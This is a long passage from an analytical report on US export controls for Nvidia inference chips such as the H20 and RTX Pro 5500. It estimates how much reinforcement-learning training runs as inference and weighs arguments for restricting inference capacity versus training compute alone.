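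Nvidia must have cut the Pro 5500's compute as well. The RTX 5090 has the same number of cores and scores about 6,700 in TPP, so the Pro 5500 has to do at least 28% less matrix arithmetic to be exempt. Tom's Hardware expects the two cards to perform alike because their core counts match, which may be true for graphics even if they differ in AI work.

The Pro 5500 has 22% less bandwidth than the RTX 5090 but 2.6 times as much memory. None of the limits on finished chips covers memory capacity, so Nvidia again improved a specification that the rules didn't limit, as it had with the H20. For large models, the extra capacity outweighs the lost bandwidth. The Pro 5500 runs the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits about 12 times as fast as the RTX 5090.

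The threshold still made memory bandwidth more expensive for Chinese buyers. At about $11,000 per card, the Pro 5500 costs roughly $8 per GB/s of bandwidth, compared with $3 for the H20 at IFP's estimated price of $12,000.

### Orders and deliveries

At first, Chinese companies didn't want these cards. Reuters' sources say that large buyers thought the RTX 6000D was overpriced in 2025, when they still hoped for better chips from Nvidia. A year later, Nvidia had discontinued the card and its price in China had doubled. Its performance hadn't changed, but buyers had fewer alternatives.

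In October 2026, Reuters' sources put orders for the Pro 5500 at more than three million from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and more than six million from China as a whole. By December, Korea JoongAng Daily reported a total of more than 10 million. These figures are a poor guide to how many cards the companies need. Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, which gives every buyer a reason to order more.

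Deliveries will be far smaller. In November, Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a Bloomberg report that buyers expected tens of thousands of cards over the next few months. 聯合新聞網's *彭博：輝達大陸客戶訂購600萬顆晶片 未來4個月估獲交付僅1%*, a Taiwanese account of the same report, adds that only two batches had confirmed dates: several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February 2027. One major buyer estimated that Chinese cloud companies would receive about 700,000 by the end of 2027.

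If the cards come close to the TPP limit, 700,000 of them would have as much peak compute as up to 212,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the total peak compute of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by April 2025, but the cards would have only 19% of those H20s' memory bandwidth. The buyers want the cards mainly for inference, according to Reuters' three sources, even though bandwidth is where the cards fall furthest short of the H20.

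Limited production capacity is holding back these deliveries more than any export limit. Nvidia is expected to give much of its capacity at the chipmaker TSMC to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. China's government could still block the purchases. The Information reported in September that the government had signalled it might allow them, but in December Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that permission to buy in bulk was still uncertain.

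### Who would a lower limit affect?

A regulator could respond to the Pro 5500 by lowering the limit to 1,300 GB/s, but that would also cover the RTX PRO 5000, an ordinary workstation card with only 4% less bandwidth. Three PRO 5000s match the H20's bandwidth at 900 watts, half the power that four RTX 4090s need. Covering the RTX 4090 would require a limit of about 1,000 GB/s, and the next candidate would be Nvidia's RTX 5080, a cheaper gaming card with 960 GB/s.

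Limits on these cards would affect many people with no interest in large AI models. Nvidia markets the RTX PRO cards for video editing, 3D design, live broadcasting and simulation. An export limit wouldn't stop an American from buying one, but foreign studios, engineers, universities and gamers might need a licence or have to accept a slower card. A worldwide cap on AI chip production that counted every card above the line would affect American buyers too.

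Gamers may already be losing out because of Chinese demand. The Pro 5500 uses the same die as the RTX 5090, with the same number of working cores, so if Chinese companies do receive 700,000 Pro 5500s, those cards will use dies that could have gone into RTX 5090s. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia earns substantially more from the workstation version. Stockton writes that Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090 to concentrate on AI customers.

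The AI OVERWATCH Act's exemption for products outside data centres would spare gamers, but whether a card qualifies depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it. The Pro 5500 is a borderline case. Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026) reports that Nvidia's product page describes it as a card for rack-mounted workstations and lists language-model inference among its uses. Nvidia also sells a server version of the PRO 6000, which it calls its most powerful Blackwell data-centre platform for AI and visual computing.

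Nvidia was also developing a server rack for 256 Pro 5500s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, but has put it on hold while it waits for guidance from the American and Chinese governments. The rack could lead the Bureau of Industry and Security to decide that the Pro 5500 was designed for data centres, in which case the card would lose its exemption from the limits on performance density. For a die of 750 mm², those limits would cut the highest unrestricted TPP from just under 4,800 to just under 2,400, about the same as the H20's.

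## How much of training now runs as inference?

Chinese companies want H20s and desktop cards mainly for inference, but chips bought for inference can also help with training by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, generating rollouts accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, but it usually takes at least half of the total time.

### The loop, step by step

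Reinforcement learning for a reasoning model repeats a round many times. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round into rollout, grading, update and synchronisation.

In the rollout step, the current model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. With 256 maths problems and 16 attempts at each, it writes 4,096 rollouts. The chip reads each problem in prefill and then writes the attempts in decode, which makes up most of the step. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth is the main limit on its speed, and one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion weights.

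A grader then scores each rollout. For maths or code, the grader can be an ordinary program that checks the answer or runs tests. For tasks that no program can check, a second model, called a reward model, gives the score. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) explains that a reward model only has to read the rollout, without generating any text. That work resembles prefill and takes very little time.

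The update turns the scores into changes to the weights. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write the tokens in the correct attempts and less likely to write those in the wrong ones. Compute limits the speed of this update, as in pre-training. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took as long as usual.

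During synchronisation, the training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. *Jet-RL* (2026) notes that this has to happen after every training step if the model is to learn only from rollouts by its latest version. The speed of synchronisation depends on the network.

Agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, need more prefill. The model has to process each tool result before generating more text, so a task with many turns shifts the rollout step away from pure decode.

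### Operations and time

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. Training the model on that token takes about six, including four for the backward pass. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation therefore accounts for 25% of the arithmetic.

The time also depends on utilisation, which is much lower in decode. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for updates, the relative times are:

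generation: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

update: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

generation's share of the time: 20 ÷ (20 + 15) = 57%

An H100 reaches 10% utilisation when it decodes about 30 conversations together with 16-bit weights, ignoring the KV cache. Generation's share of the time falls to 40% at 20% utilisation, and rises to 73% at 5% and 87% at 2%. Discarding rollouts has the same effect as lowering utilisation, so a developer who trains on only half of the generated tokens would spend 73% of the time on generation at 10% utilisation.

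Epoch AI assumes overall utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training, and attributes the difference to the amount of inference in reinforcement learning. The example above works out at 23% overall, which is slightly optimistic compared with Epoch's range for reinforcement learning.

### What have developers measured?

*History Rhymes* (2025) reports the highest measured shares, for models that reason at length about maths and code. *RollPacker* (2025) gives a breakdown for tasks that another model grades. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed a software engineering agent on 32 H800s. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) used a model with only 1.5 billion weights on four Nvidia A40s.

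| Measurement | Workload | Share of time spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |
| *History Rhymes* | Maths, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *RollPacker* | Tasks graded by another model | 71% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production requests with long reasoning | 58% |
| Gao and colleagues | Software-engineering agent | 54% (generation only) |
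| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Small model, checkable answers | at least 50% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary production requests | 49% |

Longer rollouts raise the share of training time spent on inference, but the share also varies between systems. *SortedRL* reports up to 70% for 16,000-token rollouts, well below the two figures in *History Rhymes* for the same length. In the agent test, updates took 23% of the time, and preparing the software environments took another 15%.

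These figures overstate the time chips spend decoding, because they include waiting. In a synchronous system, the update can't start until the last rollout finishes. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout step. Gao and colleagues report that in a large run at Alibaba, the longest response in each step was more than five times the average length. Near the end of a step, each chip has only a few conversations left, which favours fast memory.

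Many developers avoid this wait by letting some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model. The rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the model, which can harm learning if that version is too old. But the two jobs no longer have to run on the same chips, or even on the same kind of chip.

### H20s for rollouts, H800s for updates

Chinese developers have both H20s and H800s, and several groups have tried combining them. *StreamRL* (2025) describes a test with a seven-billion-weight model in which 32 H20s generated rollouts in one data centre while H800s trained the model in another. The mixed system had 23–31% higher throughput per unit of hardware cost than one in a single data centre. The link between the sites caused little delay because only new weights had to cross it in bulk. Even for a 72-billion-weight model, the transfer reportedly took less than 10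 seconds over an 80-gigabit link, under 2% of each round. Sending 16-bit weights would take at least 14 seconds, so the figure is presumably for 8-bit weights.

In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent, at $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. In the mixed cluster, their scheduler assigned rollouts to the H20s and updates to the H800s. This raised training throughput by 31–50% over systems with one kind of chip, across models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

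Their costs per token show why mixing works. The table uses the figures for the smallest model and assumes the developer trains once on every generated token. It leaves out the units because only the ratios matter.

| Chips | Cost of generation | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 for both | 5.58 | 1.66 | 7.24 |
| H20 for both | 2.06 | 5.16 | 7.22 |
| H20 for generation, H800 for updates | 2.06 | 1.66 | 3.72 |

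On these figures, generation is 77% of the cost of reinforcement learning on H800s but only 29% on H20s, so the share of training that runs as inference depends on both the chip and the workload. Using both kinds of chip would cut the total cost almost in half before any losses from moving data or synchronizing the two groups, but the measured gains were smaller.

The H20's advantage in generation comes from its lower price. An H800 costs 2.85 times as much per hour as an H20 and 2.72 times as much per generated token, so each H20 generated tokens about 95% as fast as an H800. For updates, one H800 matched nearly nine H20s, more than the 6.7 that peak compute suggests, so the H20s must have reached lower utilisation than the H800s. Yan and colleagues attribute this to poor scaling across many chips. They also treat five H20s as equal to one H800 in theoretical compute, which is too few.

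Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built a larger system, RollArt, for training agents. It runs updates on H800s, software environments on ordinary processors, and grading on servers that it rents only when needed. By default it sends rollouts to H20s, but a developer can send tasks with many turns to H800s. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of task on two H800s and on six H20s, which cost about the same:

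- In FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model kept rereading a growing history.
- In a maths task with fewer than five turns and long reasoning, the H20s needed 49–79% of the H800s' time.

The second result again depends on price. Six H20s beat two H800s, but each H20 was only 42–68% as fast as each H800.

The main experiment used 96 H800s and 32 H20s to train models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For the largest model, RollArt's steps were 2.05 times as fast as those of a synchronous system on 128 H800s, and 1.31 times as fast as those of the best asynchronous one, at about 83% of the hourly cost. Most of the 2.05-fold gain came from software, since an asynchronous system without H20s achieved much of it. To isolate the effect of the chips, Gao and colleagues kept 32 H800s for updates and ran rollouts on each of three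 clusters of equal cost. Steps were 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast with 64 H800s and 24 H20s as with 72 H800s, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as with 208 H20s. The H20s alone were the slowest because many agent tasks need so much prefill.

A developer can also split a single rollout between chips, running prefill on H800s and decode on H20s. In RollArt, this made rollouts 3–5% faster for a conventional model and 11–21% faster for a mixture-of-experts model. *Prorsa* (2026), which lets chips switch between prefill and decode as demand changes, reports rollouts 1.11 to 4.05 times as fast as when every chip does both.

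Alibaba used RollArt to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights for its coding product Qoder, on more than 3,000 chips for a week. It assigned five chips to generating rollouts for every one that updated the weights. The chips doing updates still spent up to 62% of a round waiting for rollouts.

### Scattered and borrowed chips

The chips that generate rollouts don't have to belong to one cluster. Prime Intellect, an American startup, trained a 32-billion-weight model with rollouts from volunteers around the world. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company ran the updates on its own trusted cluster. After each update, relay servers sent the volunteers' machines 62 GB of new weights for generating more rollouts, which took about 14 minutes on average to deliver. A validator checked samples of the returned rollouts by running prefill on them,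 which is up to 100 times as fast as generating them, and expelled anyone caught cheating.

These delays meant that the model learned from rollouts at least two steps old. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rollouts up to four steps old hadn't slowed learning. An update on the main cluster took about 22 minutes, long enough for the volunteers' machines to generate most of the next batch, so the training chips were seldom idle.

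Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as the updates. One reason is that they discarded every group of attempts with identical scores and asked for more. But generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on one takes six, so a ratio of 4.5 would mean that the volunteers generated 13 or 14 tokens for each one used in training. The figure may therefore partly reflect the capacity of the volunteers' chips rather than the number of operations they performed.

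INTELLECT-2 reports that volunteers could use consumer cards, but not how many did. Some contributed whole servers of H100s. The model's weights alone would fill most of the memory of three RTX 4090s, while a single RTX Pro 5500 could hold them with 22 GB left for KV caches. The project shows that rollouts can be generated on scattered machines over ordinary internet connections, but it is weaker evidence that gaming cards can supply many of them.

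The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the reasoning model it started from. It scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 maths contest, up from 76.6, but 81.5 on a test of following instructions, down from 83.4. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received.

A company can also generate rollouts on the chips that serve its customers. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that does this by borrowing capacity from a live service. For a 32-billion-weight model, the developers had 16 H800s for rollouts and 32 for updates, and could borrow up to 64 more from a separate serving cluster. An inspector at that cluster would find ordinary inference software running as usual, though some of its output would be going to training.

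### Synthetic data

Models also generate training data for other models. Prime Intellect, for example, had earlier collected two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike rollouts, such data doesn't have to come from the model being trained, so the chips generating it don't need updated weights. Developers can generate the data months in advance, in another country, and reuse it for several models.

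Models can write training tasks as well as answers. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the American company Cursor, reports that the company's coding model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. To create some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and the program's tests grade the result. Cursor made harder tasks during the training run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

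Distillation, in which one model learns from another, can also start with inference. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as maths and coding, then combined them. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains that the combined V4-Flash model wrote its own answers to training prompts, and training corrected them. DeepSeek describes the same two stages for the larger V4-Pro.

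H20s can do this work in large batches, since no user is waiting. Each H20 reached 714 tokens a second in Ant Group's busiest test. At that rate, 1,000 of them would generate a trillion tokens in about 16 days, with additional chips needed to process the prompts. An export rule that exempted inference would exempt this work too, even if every token were used to train a stronger model.

### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning?

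How much this matters depends on what share of a model's total training is reinforcement learning, and the evidence on that share is poor. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that the leading laboratories are focusing on increasing compute for reinforcement learning, but they don't give a figure.

Cursor reports the highest figures. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold and used more compute after pre-training the base model than during it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor continues pre-training it before reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two phases for the previous version. The 85% includes both phases, so it is an upper limit for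 reinforcement learning, and it comes from a company promoting its own product.

The lowest figure is for DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek V4*, an anonymous online summary, puts that model's post-training cost at more than 10% of its pre-training cost, or at least 9% of the total. It gives no figure for V4.

If generation takes 57% of the time in reinforcement learning, these two figures imply that between 5% and 48% of a model's total training runs as inference. The range is wide partly because DeepSeek did its own pre-training, while Cursor could devote nearly all its training to improving a model that Moonshot had already pre-trained. None of this evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI also warns that there is little public data on the scaling of reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since OpenAI's early reasoning models,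 o1 and o3. Older estimates of reinforcement learning's share of training may therefore be a poor guide to current models.

### What fast memory can't replace

Reinforcement learning needs a good base model, and making one is mostly limited by compute. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better a model did in pre-training, the more it gained from reinforcement learning. A developer with only H20s would pay about three times as much for that pre-training as one with H800s, if the cost of updates in *AReaL-Hex* is a fair guide. The updates in reinforcement learning also cost more on H20s.

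H20s are therefore most valuable to a developer who also has compute-rich chips. In the cost comparison above, adding H20s to a stock of H800s cut the cost of reinforcement learning by 49%. That would save about 4% of total training costs if reinforcement learning made up 9% of them, and 41% if it made up 85%. The 49% figure comes from small models at Chinese rental prices, and the savings would be smaller for agent tasks with a lot of prefill.

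But a developer doesn't need to own all the compute-rich chips used to train its model. Cursor started from a base model that anyone can download, and a Chinese company with many H20s and few H800s could do the same. It would still need chips for the updates, which took about one in six chips in Alibaba's run.

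## How much capability does inference hardware add after training?

Inference hardware also adds capability after training. Its owner can let a model reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, run more copies of it, or get answers sooner. Test results rise with spending on inference but eventually flatten, and where they flatten depends largely on the model's training.

### Harder problems, more copies, faster answers

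The speed of one long chain of reasoning depends on bandwidth per chip, because the model writes it one token at a time. For the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, stored at 8 bits, reasoning for 50,000 tokens takes at least 16 minutes on an H20 and at least 36 on an RTX PRO 6000, including the time to read the growing KV cache. Extra cards shorten the wait only if they split every layer of the model among them. The slower card eventually produces the same answer, so a user who can wait can still use it for hard problems.

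Repeated attempts depend on the total output of all the chips. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in three chance of succeeding, three attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success, and ten give 98%. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes about 700 attempts to reach 50%. Slow chips in different cities can share this work, since no attempt depends on the result of another. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a program can check it but hard without any way to check.

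The number of copies of a model that a country can run depends on its chips' arithmetic speed as well as their total memory bandwidth. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that China had about a million H20s in April 2025. At the speeds Ant Group measured for DeepSeek-R1, those chips could decode 12 million conversations at 35 tokens a second each, or 48 million at 15, with more chips needed for prefill. At 48 million, the H20s would be close to the limit of their arithmetic speed.

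Using chips for longer reasoning leaves fewer to run copies of the model. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can run only 1% as many copies. That would reduce the 12 million conversations to 120,000.

### What does extra spending buy?

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports one of the few tests with published budgets. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős that he considered significant and difficult. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

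A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none with the same budget. Astra's two solutions used 73% and 82% of the money allowed but only about a fifth of the time, so cheaper tokens would have helped more than faster ones.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

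| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much solved five problems instead of two, at about $67,000 for each additional solution. Yet the cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total. Most of the other spending went on failed attempts, including 172 on the problems that remained unsolved.

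Published costs often leave out failed attempts. In August 2026, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the results were fantastic for $2,000, but cautioned that this figure excluded failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

Extra inference seems to have helped Astra only on problems of middling difficulty. It solved two problems every time, three some of the time, and the rest never. Every successful attempt on those three cost more than $300, so the larger budgets mattered as well as the repetition. Epoch AI stresses that these attempts were unsystematic and don't count towards Astra's score. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. An earlier OpenAI proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

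Other people's results show that many of the problems Astra failed were solvable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI doesn't list what those proofs cost, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from more inference.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, combined benchmark results from many models to plot scores against tokens used. He grouped the runs by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens and then flattened for the models released in every half-year. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores peaked.

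He also estimated how much inference can replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (He writes that the difference is 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) The difference in arithmetic is probably smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer weights. If the larger model had three times as many weights, the smaller one would need about five times as much arithmetic for the same score.

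Extra inference compute is a weaker substitute for training compute on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second trained with nine times the compute. The larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained at least as much per extra token on tau2-bench.

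Each point on these curves averages different models, so the curves don't follow one model as its budget grows. No score can exceed 100%, so some of the flattening may come from tests that had become too easy.

In a game with perfect scoring, inference can add far more. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Without searching ahead, its final network had a rating of 3,055, which is about professional level. With search, which ran the same network thousands of times per move, its rating was 5,185, far above any human's. The result shows that one set of weights can perform at very different levels, but it is a poor guide to tasks such as planning a business, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

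### The case for treating inference capacity as strategic

Venkat Somala, who had worked for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made this case in the newsletter ChinaTalk while Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely in China. His article, *Ban the H20*, argued that US controls targeted pre-training just as progress was shifting to inference. He gave three reasons. Reasoning models do better when they generate more tokens, agents keep using inference for as long as they work, and automated researchers could design and test improvements to AI itself, with more inference allowing more of them to work in parallel.

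Somala expects the last of these to compound, because a small lead in inference would produce better research agents, which would extend the lead. He does not measure this effect. He also notes that automated research needs training compute to run the experiments the agents propose, so a country with only H20s would have more ideas than it could test.

His argument about timing is stronger. Old chips stay useful for inference longer than for training, since their memory bandwidth falls behind more slowly than their compute. A late ban would therefore leave a buyer with a stock of chips that stayed useful for years. Inference also suits China's scattered data centres. Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher who said that many of the country's supposed 10,000-chip clusters were really disconnected groups of chips. Such groups can't easily train one large model together, but each can run copies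 of a trained one.

Somala goes further by suggesting that China could overtake the United States in total inference. With a fifteenth of the hardware but 30 times the efficiency, China would do twice as much. This assumes that American companies wouldn't copy the more efficient methods. DeepSeek had published its methods, but Somala says Chinese laboratories might withhold future ones.

Others made similar arguments to the Trump administration. A letter to Howard Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee in 2025 argued that new models relied on chips like the H20 because the models' performance improved with inference. That July, twenty national security experts wrote to Lutnick to oppose resuming sales, calling the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" (ARI, 2025). They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term (Nextgov,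 *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, 2025).

IFP proposed two possible rules based on this argument. The government could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that was already controlled as a separate component, or it could add memory bandwidth to the existing limits on TPP and performance density. IFP thought the first would be simpler and the second easier to update.

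Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, puts more weight on the number of copies. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025, he argued that a country with ten times as much compute as its rival essentially has ten times as many AI "employees". He developed the idea in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which puts US compute at roughly ten times China's. But its chart gives the two countries shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of about six.

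Running ten times as many agents doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much useful work. If a fifth of a research project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, ten times as many agents would finish it only 3.6 times as fast, and no number of agents could finish it more than five times as fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls how far AI research can run in parallel a critical and overlooked factor. Higher bandwidth per chip would shorten sequential steps that consist of reasoning, but not laboratory experiments or long training runs.

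### The case for restricting only training

The opposing case starts from the fact that inference hardware is only as dangerous as the models available to run on it. If no model above some capability level existed and nobody could train one, extra H20s would only run weaker models for longer and in greater numbers. Those models' results on the hardest tasks would level off, and if they did so below the dangerous level, a regulator could leave inference chips unrestricted.

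Some evidence suggests that on the hardest problems, a buyer with the best hardware and a weak model may only pay for more failures. Four of the five models in the Erdős test solved no problems, at a cost of $300 per problem, and Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* applies a version of the argument to relations with China, without fully endorsing it. In his account, US policy had aimed to stop China from building frontier models but not to hold back its economy, and China had adapted by planning to use AI throughout its industries. A ban on inference chips would threaten that plan, and China might respond with sabotage, new limits on rare materials or a faster move against Taiwan. Americans who thought the United States was winning would have reason to avoid provoking such a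 response.

Leicht also responds to the objection that H20s free other chips for training. He agrees that they do, but argues that limiting China's total compute would look like limiting its economic growth. This argument is about how China would react, so it doesn't change how much training capacity the H20s add.

Leicht's technical premise is less secure. He writes that a buyer with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model, but by the earlier calculation, 21,700 H20s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

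Heim also notes that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with few chips can concentrate them on one important run. It runs short later, when it tries to serve millions of users or run many experiments at once. Denying a country chips therefore restricts its use of AI more than its ability to train a single strong model, which is the opposite of what a training-only policy needs.

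### Open weights and stolen weights

A training-only policy also fails if the buyer can get someone else's model, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The policy gives more protection the further open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Recent estimates suggest the gap is short, but they are indirect. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a commentary critical of export controls, puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. This estimate compares countries, not open models, and a Chinese company could keep its best model private. But several leading Chinese models are open, including Kimi K3. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes the gap between that model and the top American models as narrow. If open models trail by only a few months, limiting Chinese training gives the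 United States little time before H20s in China can run models of similar strength.

More inference can shorten the gap further on some tasks. In Ruiloba Portilla's figures for GPQA Diamond, using 14 times as many tokens made up for having a tenth of the training compute. A buyer could use that many tokens on a few important problems, but not for every user. The owner of the better model can also use more inference, so the extra tokens help the buyer reach an older result sooner but don't necessarily let it catch up.

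A worldwide training limit would avoid the race between countries, but it wouldn't deal with models already in circulation, because governments can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A training-only limit would therefore have to take effect before anyone released a model that was dangerous when run with a lot of inference compute.

Stealing a trained model removes the gap altogether. As Heim explains in ChinaTalk, training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. The thief still needs hardware to run it. *Scaling inference* argues that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model, and that among states, the one with the most chips and power could still win. Ord expects theft to become somewhat less attractive if running a model costs far more than it does now.

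That protection is weak against someone who wants to do only a few tasks. At 4 bits, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit on nine 96 GB H20s, worth about $108,000 at IFP's estimated price, not counting memory for the KV cache. Astra's successful proofs cost between $47 and $1,384 each. If a harmful task cost about as much, a small group could pay for it. Ord warns that inference scaling could let more models reach the level needed for some kinds of misuse, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. But choosing the right answer from many attempts would be much harder for a weapon design than for a mathematical proof, which can be checked automatically.

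Controls on inference chips would do little against such a group, which needs only a handful of chips. These controls matter more against a state or a large company that wants to run millions of copies of a model.

### What happens to compute governance?

Some laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Ord argues that inference weakens such thresholds, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference.

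Ruiloba Portilla wrote his analysis partly as a reply to Ord. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, though the conclusions are his own. The two nearly agree on how much more inference compute three tenfold steps would take. Ord's figure is 10,000 times as much. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 14 times the tokens per step gives about 3,000 times, and his rounded rate gives about 16,000. They differ on whether a model can keep improving through all three steps. Ruiloba Portilla thinks it would usually stop earlier. Ord acknowledges such plateaus but notes that developers keep raising them, and that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

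Neither Ord nor Caparelli Piochi concludes that governments should abandon training thresholds. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models trained in long reasoning, and testing models with large inference budgets. Caparelli Piochi builds on Ord's work in *The Inference Gap*, a critique of rules centred on training. In February 2025, Ord predicted in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. By October he was more cautious, expecting this growth only to "somewhat lower" that importance.

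Ord and Heim seem to disagree about chip controls. Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of data centres to become less effective at containing AI, because inference can run at smaller sites with many owners. Heim agreed in the ChinaTalk interview that reasoning models strengthen the case for export controls, because each user now needs more compute. He also thought the ban on HBM sold separately from processors probably affected inference more than training, although the government hadn't given that as its motive.

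Both can be right, because they describe different aims. A government will find it harder to stop every small site from running a model, but it may still be able to limit how many copies a rival country runs. Limiting bandwidth per chip achieves the second aim only if the buyer can't make up the loss with more chips.

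## Do new algorithms and memory designs move the line?

Whether an H20 or an H100 generates text faster depends partly on how the model stores the conversation. In one test of the step that reads the stored conversation, a 141 GB H20 was 35% faster than an H800 (an H100 with slower links) with one storage format, but the H800 was 5.5 times as fast with another. Newer chips also make memory bandwidth a less clear dividing line, because some use slow memory for inference and others get most of their speed from memory that a DRAM limit doesn't cover.

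### Multi-head latent attention

Attention is the step where a model uses the earlier part of a conversation. For each new token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, compares it with the stored key of every earlier token, and uses the results to mix those tokens' stored values. Many units called heads do this in parallel.

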